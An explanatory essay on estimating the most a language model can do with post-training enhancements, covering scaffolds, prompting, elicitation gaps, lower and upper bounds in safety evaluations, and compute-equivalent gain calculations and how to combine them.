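# Estimating the Most a Language Model Can Do with Known Enhancements

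## What is being estimated when people ask the most a model could do?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The amount of calculation involved is called training compute. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller body of data, often to bring out particular skills or habits. Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses some compute for every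 answer.

How well a model performs depends on how it is used as well as how it was trained. The same weights give better results with a clearer request, a search engine or several attempts at the problem. A technique that raises performance after the initial training is called a post-training enhancement, or enhancement for short. Elicitation is the deliberate effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Both have become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier progress came largely from training bigger models on more data, while recent progress has come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra compute at the time of use.

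A test score therefore depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts the testers chose, as well as on the model's weights. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is only a claim about one testing configuration. The most a model could do is what it could do in the best configuration, which may be one that nobody has yet put together.

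### Five kinds of enhancement

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues sorted the enhancements then in use into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and data.

Tools are other software the model can call. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can send the numbers to a calculator and copy the result into its answer. Prompting changes only the text the model receives. For example, a user who wants customer complaints sorted by topic can put a few correctly sorted complaints before the new one, and a large enough model will often pick up the pattern without further training.

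A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is a program around the model that runs its actions, tools and memory. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold in 2023, kept GPT-4 working on long tasks by having it break a goal into sub-tasks, order them, store them and carry them out. Solution choice means generating several answers and submitting one of them. The simplest version is majority voting, which submits the most common answer. If a model answers "5" on fifty attempts at a problem and "4" on twenty, the system submits "5".

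Data enhancements improve the material for fine-tuning. Standard text-cleaning software often strips the symbols out of mathematical papers. Minerva's developers, who were building a model for mathematics and science, wrote software that kept the symbols. They fine-tuned an existing model on the resulting text and got much higher scores on mathematics problems.

The kinds of enhancement overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several candidate answers, but they require different skills and access. Anyone who can send text to a model can change the prompt, and a competent programmer can write a scaffold. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a developer who offers it as a service. All of these cost little compared with training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning typically uses under 1% of the original training compute, though some enhancements made each answer at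 least a hundred times more expensive to produce. They concluded that many more people can enhance a leading model than could train one.

### One model, three users

The maximum elicitable capability of a model is the best performance that someone could reach with it. It has a definite value only once we fix the task, the permitted enhancements, the skill of whoever applies them, the budget and the date. Let S be the set of systems that a given actor could build from the model with those enhancements, within that budget and by that date, and let P(s) be the performance of system s on the task. The maximum elicitable capability is the largest P(s) for any s in S.

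In an invented example, the task is to find and repair 100 software faults using one model. A casual user with a paid chat subscription pastes in each error message, accepts the first suggestion each time, and repairs 30 of the faults.

There is good evidence that people using a model casually get much less from it than it can do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible. When given the full scenarios directly, the three models in the study named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations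 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some necessary information. When a model did name a relevant condition, users often failed to include it in their final answer.

The 34.5% is the average score participants achieved with 2024 models, not the most they could have achieved. A participant who pasted in the whole scenario and copied out the reply would presumably have come close to the models' own score. So even "the casual user's maximum" is ambiguous until someone specifies how much skill to assume. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), a study of data-science students, found that technically experienced students gave the model clearer context and broke their problems into parts, while novices tended to turn to it only once they were stuck.

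Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar shortfall among people with far more time. Their participants, all new to biology, could consult several leading models and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On a molecular biology test they averaged 0.253, while the best model working alone scored 0.492. The novices did better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 0.278 to its 0.211. I would not rely on that result as evidence that people added something of their own, because a few participants had found questions from the exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

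Suppose a company's engineers use the same model through a programming interface. They write a scaffold that lets it run the software's own tests, and have it try again when a repair fails. They get 55 repairs without changing its weights.

Published scores show gaps of this kind. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a scaffold from the model's developer. How carefully a scaffold is set up can matter even more than which scaffold is used. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Professionals did that work too, so skill also varies among experts.

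Other results show much smaller differences between scaffolds. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether models can organise scattered information, found that changing the scaffold moved the score by at most 2.3 points for seven of nine models, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that software repair scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This does not establish that stronger models need less help, because the narrower range pools two different models and the 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro is evidence against the idea. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that even which scaffold does better varies from one model to another, so a team cannot assume that the scaffold that helped last year's model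 most will also help this year's model most.

The third user is a well-funded group that holds the weights. It may be the developer, or it may have downloaded published weights or stolen them. The group can do everything the company did. It can also fine-tune the model on thousands of solved faults, train away the model's refusals, and train a second model to rate candidate repairs. It can then pay for hundreds of attempts at each fault. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one such method, which rates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and submits the best, multiplies the cost of an answer by about 200. The group repairs 70 faults.

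In theory, the group's maximum is at least as high as the company's, because the group's set S contains every system the company could build. This holds only if the group's engineers are at least as good as the company's, which money does not guarantee.

The same model therefore has maxima of 30, 55 and 70, and all three will change over time. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, requires no additional training. When researchers described it in 2022, users could get better results from large models that already existed. The maximum for a given date covers the enhancements known on that date, and the same weights may have a higher maximum a year later.

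The gains can disappear when the task changes. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. It showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it could use the translation system. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank on the same tasks under different scaffolds, with higher values meaning more similar rankings. The values ranged from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has models reproduce published research. The low value is very uncertain (its interval reaches up to 0.577), but the two intervals do not overlap.

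### Lower bounds, best estimates and upper bounds

Suppose an evaluator works on the imaginary model for a month, with a good scaffold but without the weights, and gets 52 repairs. That result is a lower bound on the maximum for anyone able to build the same system, but not for a casual user, who couldn't build it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the evaluation measured and the best result that was reachable. For the group holding the weights, who could reach 70 repairs, the gap is 18. In real cases nobody knows the best reachable result, so nobody can calculate the gap.

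The evaluator might still give a best estimate of the group's maximum, perhaps 65, knowing that it could be too high or too low. An upper bound is a much stronger claim, because it means that nothing the group could build would score higher. A hundred is an upper bound simply because the test has only a hundred repairs, but any lower figure needs an argument about systems that nobody has tried. A single valid success is enough to establish a lower bound (the model must not have memorised the answers, for example), whereas a long run of failures may show only that the testers missed something.

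A lower bound on what a model can do is useful to evaluators who look for dangerous abilities. If a model has already done the dangerous thing under test, the case for safeguards does not depend on how much further it could go. A low score is much less conclusive. Davidson and colleagues advised evaluators to apply the best available enhancements and still treat the result as a lower bound, because later enhancements may raise it. Lower bounds are also useful commercially, since a developer can promise a customer what its own engineers have already made the model do.

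A developer who wants to release a model without extra protection needs an upper bound on the model's capabilities that falls below the level of danger. Such a bound is hard to establish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

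The bound also has to specify which people it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which developers describe how they manage severe risks, grades developers partly on whether their elicitation matches what likely attackers would attempt. One developer had committed to eliciting well enough to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", and listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools. The reviewers gave it half marks on this criterion because it had not connected this work to what attackers would do. I think they were right, because an upper bound on what a casual user could do with a model does not hold for a group that has the weights.

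Forecasters mostly want the best estimate. Someone predicting when AI systems will manage a week-long software project loses accuracy by guessing too high or too low. Using lower bounds on capability will tend to make the predicted date too late, and using cautious upper bounds will make it too early.

### Two routes to an answer

Researchers estimate the maximum in two ways. One is to measure the gain from each enhancement separately, express it as the increase in training compute that would have brought the same improvement, and multiply the results. This assumes that each enhancement adds as much on top of the others as it did alone, or that researchers know how much its gain changes. The other is to test the whole system, as in the elicitation guidelines of METR, then called ARC Evals. A team assembles the strongest version it can, fixes the failures that are easy to fix and scores the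 resulting system. This assumes that the team came close, in skill, time and money, to the actor whose maximum is being estimated.

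## How is the gain from an enhancement converted into training compute?

Enhancements help with different tasks, and tests score them in different units, so there is no obvious way to compare their gains. One technique may let a model solve ten more of every hundred math problems, while another improves its predictions of the next word in a news article. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed expressing both gains as amounts of training compute, because researchers had already found a strong relationship between training compute and performance across many tasks. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement.

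Their paper introduced the method. Its figures are now mainly useful as history and worked examples, because they describe models that are several generations old.

### The four steps

The calculation for one enhancement on one test goes as follows.

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance q of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
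3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach q.
4. Divide C′ by C. The ratio is the CEG.

All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning that their developers balanced model size against the amount of training text to get the best performance from the compute they had. If an unenhanced model trained with compute C has performance p = f(C), then the CEG is f⁻¹(q)/C.

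A CEG of 5 means that an unenhanced model with five times the training compute would do as well on the test as the enhanced model. The enhancement may still be less useful overall than five times the compute, because more training tends to help with many tasks at once, while an enhancement such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

The first two steps require only test results. The third is harder because it concerns a model that usually doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues estimated C′ entirely from scores that other researchers had published, either by comparing pairs of models or by fitting a curve.

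### Two worked calculations

Toolformer, the small tool-using model, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. It started from GPT-J, which took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. An unenhanced model would need more than GPT-3's compute to match Toolformer on these tests, so the CEG on them is greater than 20.

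This is a lower bound because Toolformer beat GPT-3 rather than matching it. The true figure could be 25 or 200, and finding it would require scores from larger unenhanced models. For question answering, Davidson and colleagues compared Toolformer with OPT-66B, which used about 7 times GPT-J's training compute, so the lower bound is only about 7. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, so its CEG there is about 1.

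A verifier is a model that rates candidate solutions so that a system can submit the best one. Early verifiers learned only from whether a solution's final answer was right. In process-based verification, people check every step of the training solutions and the verifier learns from their judgements. This raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 percentage points. Converting that gain into training compute requires a curve relating scores to compute. For this, Davidson and colleagues looked at two models with ordinary verifiers. The smaller scored 52%, and the larger, with about 200 times the training compute, scored 72%.

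The conversion uses an assumed log-linear relationship, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If gaining 20 points takes 200 times as much compute, gaining one point takes 200^(1/20), or about 1.3, times as much, and gaining 8 points takes 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much.

A straight line fits any two points, so these two scores provide no evidence that the relationship is log-linear. Other curves pass through both published scores and give different estimates. If the first tenfold increase in compute brought 12 of the 20 points, the 8-point gain from 52% would require 10^(8/12), or 4.6, times as much compute. If the first tenfold increase brought only 4 points, the same gain would require about 21 times as much.

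The estimate depends even more on the assumption when the gain is larger than the difference between the models on the curve. LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible sequences of actions, scored 39 points more than an earlier scaffold on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training compute differed by an estimated factor of ten, were only 15 points apart. The same arithmetic gives 10^(39/15), or about 400, but it relies on the line continuing far beyond the two models that define it. Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain and left it out of their main table.

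### Eight gains and what they cost

The table lists eight of Davidson and colleagues' estimates. One-time cost is the compute for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. Running cost is the compute for each answer, as a multiple of what it was before the enhancement.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (fine-tuning to use tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; over 7 on question answering; about 1 on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
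| Memory retrieval (looking up similar text in a database) | Over 43 on one text-prediction test; about 1 on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Few-shot prompting (showing solved examples) | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 |
| LATS scaffold | Over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | About 80 |
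| Verification (rating 100 candidates, submitting the best) | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Process-based feedback for a verifier | About 8 on mathematics | About 0.001% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

Few-shot prompting and verification have the same CEG here, but verification takes much more compute to run. The CEG doesn't reflect this because it compares only the two models' training compute. The extra compute hardly matters to someone who wants to show once that a model can do something, but a company that answers millions of questions a day could find it too expensive.

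Some of the low compute figures also need qualifying. Process-based feedback leaves the compute needed to run the system unchanged (a ratio of 1) only when compared with a system that already has a verifier and generates many candidates. Its fine-tuning took very little compute, but people had to judge about 800,000 steps, which is more than 1,100 hours of work at five seconds a step. Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations also takes little compute, but it requires a better model as the teacher, so it can't raise the maximum for the best existing model.

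Most of the gains in the paper are between 5 and 30. The figures in the thousands in its main table, such as the one for InstructGPT, are all for combinations of enhancements.

### Where the measure misleads

Under the log-linear assumption, if an enhancement adds d points and a tenfold increase in training compute adds b points, the CEG is 10^(d/b). An enhancement that adds 6 points has a CEG of about 3 on a test where tenfold compute adds 12 points, and a CEG of 1,000 on a test where tenfold compute adds only 2 points. The enhancement adds the same number of points on both tests, but its CEG is larger on the second because extra training helps less there.

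Estimates for a single technique vary enormously from test to test. Few-shot prompting has an estimated CEG of 26 on SuperGLUE, but *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, lists two tasks on which its CEG exceeds 200 and six on which it is between 1 and 2.

The CEG has no meaning on some tasks. A bare language model can't run code, browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, so no amount of training compute C′ would let it match a model whose scaffold lets it do those things. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no CEG for many of the scaffolds they reviewed. They suggested comparing one scaffold with another, which would avoid the problem but measure only the improvement over the first scaffold. This is a serious gap in the method because much of what people now want to forecast is agent work of this kind.

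Even where the measure is meaningful, the published comparisons were often poor. Toolformer and GPT-3 have different designs and training data, so the bound of 20 is strict only if unenhanced GPT-J would have fallen on the same curve as GPT-3. The figure for learning from a larger model compares Orca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, with ChatGPT, whose training compute was not public. Davidson and colleagues thought it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and used a midpoint of about 10.

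Models that are not compute-optimal cause another error. The original figures for chain-of-thought prompting came from PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest, with 540 billion parameters (weights), was trained on too little text for its size. With enough text it would have scored higher, and the smaller model with chain-of-thought prompting would have matched a model trained with less compute, so the published CEG is too high.

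Davidson and colleagues checked this in an appendix, using newer models from Anthropic that were probably closer to optimal. They fitted a line through the scores of models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters and estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting on eight tests. The CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them, compared with more than 9 on many of the original tests. Better-trained models explain only part of the drop, because most of the new tests also involved less mathematics and symbol manipulation, where writing out the reasoning helps most.

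On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, the CEG was 0.05, which would make chain-of-thought prompting equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. The figure was this low because the larger unenhanced model had scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a higher score corresponded to less compute. Davidson and colleagues dismissed the number as meaningless and noted that the prompting had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points.

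The choice of tests also pushes the estimates up. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to publish results on tasks that suit it, and they are more likely to include a larger unenhanced model for comparison when their method beats it. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest CEG from all the suitable pairs of models on a test, which raises the estimates further. Keeping the highest is reasonable if every pair gives a valid lower bound, since the highest bound is the most informative, but when scores are noisy it also favours pairs whose CEG was inflated by chance.

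Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for tests that favoured an enhancement by estimating each gain on an "average task". They sorted tests into types such as mathematics, coding and question answering, and reduced the CEG of techniques that helped with only some types. One web-browsing enhancement had a CEG of 20 on question answering, which they lowered to 8 for the average task. They put Toolformer at about 7 and chain-of-thought prompting at about 3, a compromise between the original figures and the appendix. They described many of these adjustments as guesswork and called for experiments.

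Davidson and colleagues accepted that individual figures could be badly wrong. They argued that many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate, and that researchers can use experiments to find the most misleading ones and correct or exclude them. From the whole collection, they concluded that enhancements can cheaply bring improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times the training compute.

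Pooling estimates helps when some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove an error that most of them share. Nearly all of these figures come from tests that the technique's inventors chose, which can make the gain look larger than it usually is. Many are also lower bounds, so the true gain may be larger than reported. The collection is good evidence that techniques that need little compute can improve performance as much as several times the training compute would on tasks that suit them, but much weaker evidence about the gain on tasks that weren't chosen to showcase the technique.

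### How the gain changes with scale

Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. A CEG measured on one model may therefore be wrong for a bigger one. Davidson and colleagues reported each gain at the scale of the original experiment rather than extrapolating.

When the gain varies with scale, two natural definitions of the CEG also give different values. The CEG could be the factor by which an unenhanced model's compute must grow to match the enhanced model, as in the four steps, or the factor by which a developer could cut compute by training a smaller model and enhancing it. Suppose unenhanced models score 20, 30 and 40 with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, while enhanced models score 25 with 1 unit and 40 with 10. An unenhanced model needs 100 units to match the score of an enhanced model with 10, so the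 first definition gives a CEG of 10. An enhanced model needs about 2.2 units to match the score of an unenhanced model with 10 (assuming a log-linear curve between the two enhanced scores), so the second definition gives about 4.6.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) deal with this by replacing the single number with a function f(C), defined so that a new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. They studied changes to the original training rather than enhancements, but the mathematics is the same. They also ran controlled experiments, as Davidson and colleagues had recommended, instead of using published scores.

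One experiment compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better level. The fitted curves imply that this factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The largest models had only about 29 million parameters, so the figures for realistic sizes are extrapolations. Some other changes, such as the choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), had about the same effect at every scale tested.

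Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured gain in efficiency depends on which older method is used for comparison. The same series of ever larger Transformers can appear to show rapid progress when compared with an LSTM, and none when compared with a recent Transformer. A forecaster who uses a CEG therefore needs to know which unenhanced model it refers to and how large that model was. The forecaster cannot simply apply the 2023 figures to a current model, because its training probably already includes several of the old enhancements.

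### The gain from reasoning training

The most prominent later use of the method was to study reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train models to do this after the original training, partly by rewarding correct answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model.

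They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at the top and bottom, to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models. This is more realistic than a straight line, which eventually predicts scores above 100%. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute to get the CEG. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the CEG was about 9. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

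Epoch AI described these figures as highly uncertain. The curves are based on few models, and nobody outside the companies knows for certain which model each reasoning model started from. The newer models on the curve also benefited from better methods in their original training. The fit counts those improvements as effects of compute, which makes the curve too steep and may make the CEG too low. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests that Epoch AI examined.

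The figure of 10 also combines two changes, since reasoning models have extra training and produce much longer answers. To separate them, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The two changes contributed about equally, which means a factor of roughly 3 from each, because the gains multiply.

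But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, an essay from October 2025, used the same data to correct for this. It compared the older model's score with what the newer one would have scored at the same answer length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the newer model scored 34 percentage points higher, but only 6 points higher at equal length. Longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain on that test, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a harder mathematics test. The 92% figure is partly a result of fitting a straight trend line near one end of the scale, where the real trend must bend, but longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain with curved lines.

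The essay divides percentage points, whereas Epoch AI divided a compute factor, so the two splits aren't directly comparable. The essay's correction is still sound, and it changes what the CEG of 10 means. Someone who limits a reasoning model to short answers should expect a gain equivalent to much less than ten times the training compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) later used the same figure to explain how OpenAI could build a better model with less training. In its illustration, $2 million of reasoning training lets a developer spend $20 million on the original training instead of $200 million. Converting a gain into a saving this way is valid only if the factor is similar at both scales, and Epoch AI cautions in a footnote that the number is rough and varies with the test.

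The unit also appears in discussions of regulation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators who set limits on training compute could add a buffer, measured in "equivalent pre-training compute", for enhancements not yet invented. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites the tenfold gain from reasoning and then examines how much computation it takes to run the models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training compute had to generate 1.6 million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 111,300 for the larger models. That is about 14 times as many, although the post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.

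In a newer approach, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected thousands of test results from models that already had their developers' post-training. They used a sigmoid to estimate the score near the top of the range for each amount of original training compute. The curve estimates what current practice can achieve with a given amount of training compute, without requiring an estimate of how the unenhanced model would perform. It covers only the enhancements that people had applied to the models in the data, and it doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

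## When can separate gains be multiplied?

A forecaster who wants one figure for several enhancements can multiply their CEGs, but the product is reliable only under two conditions, which follow from the definition of the CEG. Gundlach and colleagues describe multiplication as the conventional assumption for gains in training efficiency: if one change makes training twice as efficient and another three times, both together should make it six times as efficient.

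### Deriving the rule

A model with training compute C can be given two enhancements, A and B. A's stand-alone gain, k_A(C), is its CEG for a model with no other enhancement. B's conditional gain on top of A, k_B|A(C), is the factor by which the compute of a model with A alone would have to grow to match a model with both. The CEG of the pair follows in three steps.

1. The model with both enhancements performs as well as a model that has only A and training compute C × k_B|A(C).
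2. A model that has only A and training compute X performs as well as an unenhanced model with compute X × k_A(X), whatever X is.
3. Setting X to the compute from step 1 gives the unenhanced model that matches the pair. Dividing its compute by C gives the CEG.

CEG_AB(C) = k_B|A(C) × k_A(C × k_B|A(C))

This holds exactly as long as performance always rises with compute. It differs from the simple product, k_A(C) × k_B(C), in two places. It uses B's conditional gain, so the simple product requires B to gain as much with A as without it. It also takes A's gain at a larger scale than C, so the simple product requires A's gain to stay the same as compute grows. (Two errors in opposite directions could cancel, but a forecaster can't count on that.)

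Multiplying compute factors is the same as adding their logarithms. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points to a test score, the rate Davidson and colleagues used for the question-answering test HotpotQA. Enhancement A alone adds 10 points, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(10/15), or 4.6. Enhancement B alone adds 12 points, which is equivalent to multiplying it by 6.3. The product of the two factors is 29, which matches the full combined gain of 22 points.

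Now suppose a test of the two together shows a gain of only 15 points, which gives the pair a CEG of 10. If A adds 10 points at every scale, B adds only 5 on top of A's 10, so B's conditional gain is 2.2 rather than 6.3.

The overlap ratio measures how far a combination falls short of the product:

overlap ratio = log CEG_AB / (log CEG_A + log CEG_B)

A ratio of 1 means that the stand-alone gains multiply. A ratio below 1 indicates overlap, where the enhancements together give less than their separate gains predict, and a ratio above 1 indicates synergy, where they give more. The ratio in the example is 0.68, which is more overlap than it may seem, because the ratio would be 0.55 even if A added nothing on top of B.

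When the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the slope cancels out and the ratio is 15 points divided by 22, or 0.68. If tenfold compute added only 10 points, the product would rise from 29 to 158 and the measured CEG of the pair from 10 to 32, but the ratio would not change. The ratio is therefore easier to compare between tests than the product, at least where a straight line is a fair description.

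The product also depends on how each gain was measured. Researchers often measure a component by removing it from a finished system, which gives its conditional gain on top of everything else. Suppose A and B each give a 2x gain alone and a 4x gain when added to the other. Together they give 8x, which is twice the product of the stand-alone gains (4x) but half the product of the gains measured by removal (16x). This may explain why Gundlach and colleagues, who relied mostly on removal, predicted a combined gain of 21.7x for a set of training changes but measured 7.9x. They call such gains sub-multiplicative, but a combined gain can fall below the product of the removal gains because the components help one another.

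### Gains that change with scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the condition on scale by modeling capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. An improvement that raises the whole line by the same amount has the same CEG at every scale, whereas one that makes the line steeper has a CEG that grows with compute. The paper's main estimates assume that all progress is of the first kind, and it leaves the size of any steepening to future work.

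Suppose A steepens the scaling curve, so that models with A gain 18 points from each tenfold increase in compute, while unenhanced models gain 15. If A adds 10 points at compute C, it adds 12.4 points at 6.3 times C, which is equivalent to 6.7 times the compute for an unenhanced model. If B is worth 6.3 times the compute at every scale, with or without A, the pair is worth 6.3 × 6.7, or about 42 times the compute, compared with 29 from multiplying their separate gains at C.

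The overlap ratio is now 1.11, which counts as synergy even though B's gain is no larger with A than without it. If we reverse the order of the calculation, A's gain is 4.6 alone and 6.7 on top of B. So the same result can be described as an effect of scale or as an interaction between enhancements. An enhancement that helps strong models more will also tend to help a model more once other enhancements have made it stronger.

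Most of the evidence on how gains change with scale concerns the original training. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their small experiments to 2023 levels of training compute and estimated that replacing the older LSTM design with an early Transformer was worth 352 times the compute. They multiplied this by 3.7 for a better balance between model size and training text and by 2.6 for changes whose effect did not depend on scale, and got about 3,360. This is a better way to multiply because it uses gains estimated at the scale the forecaster cares about. However, the result is very sensitive to the difference between the two designs' scaling slopes. Changing that difference by 25% can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

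*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says these results show conclusively that algorithmic progress should not be modelled as a constant multiplier on compute. "Conclusively" seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models. The paper also suggests why the pattern might not hold everywhere. Developers may have found methods that work better at large scales because they were scaling up at the time, and people working with fixed compute might find methods that suit small training runs.

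For enhancements, the direct evidence is thin. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that nobody has worked out how the CEG of reasoning training varies with compute. It gives a reason to expect the CEG to grow with compute, which is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model does successfully, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. The gain from other techniques may shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but hurt at high enough compute.

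*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) discusses multi-query attention, a training change that reduces the memory a model needs. Its value was easy to miss because its first tests used mostly small models, where memory was not a major concern. It became important only as models grew. Anyone multiplying gains measured on small models would have counted it as a factor of about 1. The same could happen with an enhancement that a small model is too weak to use.

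### Three meanings of independence

People may justify multiplying the gains from two enhancements by saying that the enhancements are independent. That could mean that their gains in points add, that they repair failures independently, or that their compute gains multiply. These claims predict different scores.

Suppose a model solves 40 of the 100 tasks on a test, and enhancements A and B each fix 20 of the 60 failures when used alone. If they fix entirely different tasks, the gains add and the model solves 80 tasks with both. If they fix exactly the same tasks, it solves 60.

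If the repairs are statistically independent, each enhancement has a one-in-three chance of repairing any failure, whether or not the other repairs it. The probability that neither repairs a given failure is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. That leaves about 27 failures, so the model solves about 73 tasks.

If the compute gains multiply, the combined score depends on how scores rise with compute. If scores rise in a straight line against log compute, the combined score is again 80. If they follow a standard S-shaped curve from 0 to 100, it is about 77, because going from 40 to 60 crosses the steepest part of the curve, and multiplying compute by the same factor again adds only 17 points.

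Whether two enhancements overlap or show synergy depends on the scale used to predict their combined effect. Suppose the model solves 75 tasks with both. This result shows overlap if we predicted that points would add or that compute gains would multiply, but slight synergy if we predicted independent repair.

Adding points can't work near the top of a test. If the model starts at 70 out of 100 and two enhancements each add 20 on their own, the sum is 110. Independent repair gives a possible score, about 97, but it assumes that all failures are equally easy to repair, which is doubtful.

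Suppose instead that neither enhancement can repair 30 of the original 60 failures, and that each has a two-in-three chance of repairing any of the other 30. Each still repairs 20 tasks alone, but together they repair about 27, for a total of 67 rather than 73. The total is lower because both enhancements succeed on the same easier tasks, not because they interfere with each other. This overlap can't be detected from the average scores for A and B alone; it requires results for each task.

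All these figures also assume that each task needs only one enhancement. If some tasks need both, such as looking up a number and then calculating with it, the combination could solve more than 80.

### The product behind InstructGPT's 3,900

The largest gain in Davidson and colleagues' main table, for InstructGPT, is a product of separate gains. To train this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following them. It then collected people's comparisons of different answers, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used that model's ratings to improve the fine-tuned one through reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested each version by how often human judges preferred its answers to a baseline model's.

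By this measure, fine-tuning gave a larger improvement over a prompted GPT-3 than making the model 30 times larger did. Reinforcement learning then gave a larger improvement over the fine-tuned model than making that model 130 times larger did. All sizes of GPT-3 had trained on the same amount of text, so these are also ratios of compute. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives the figure of over 3,900.

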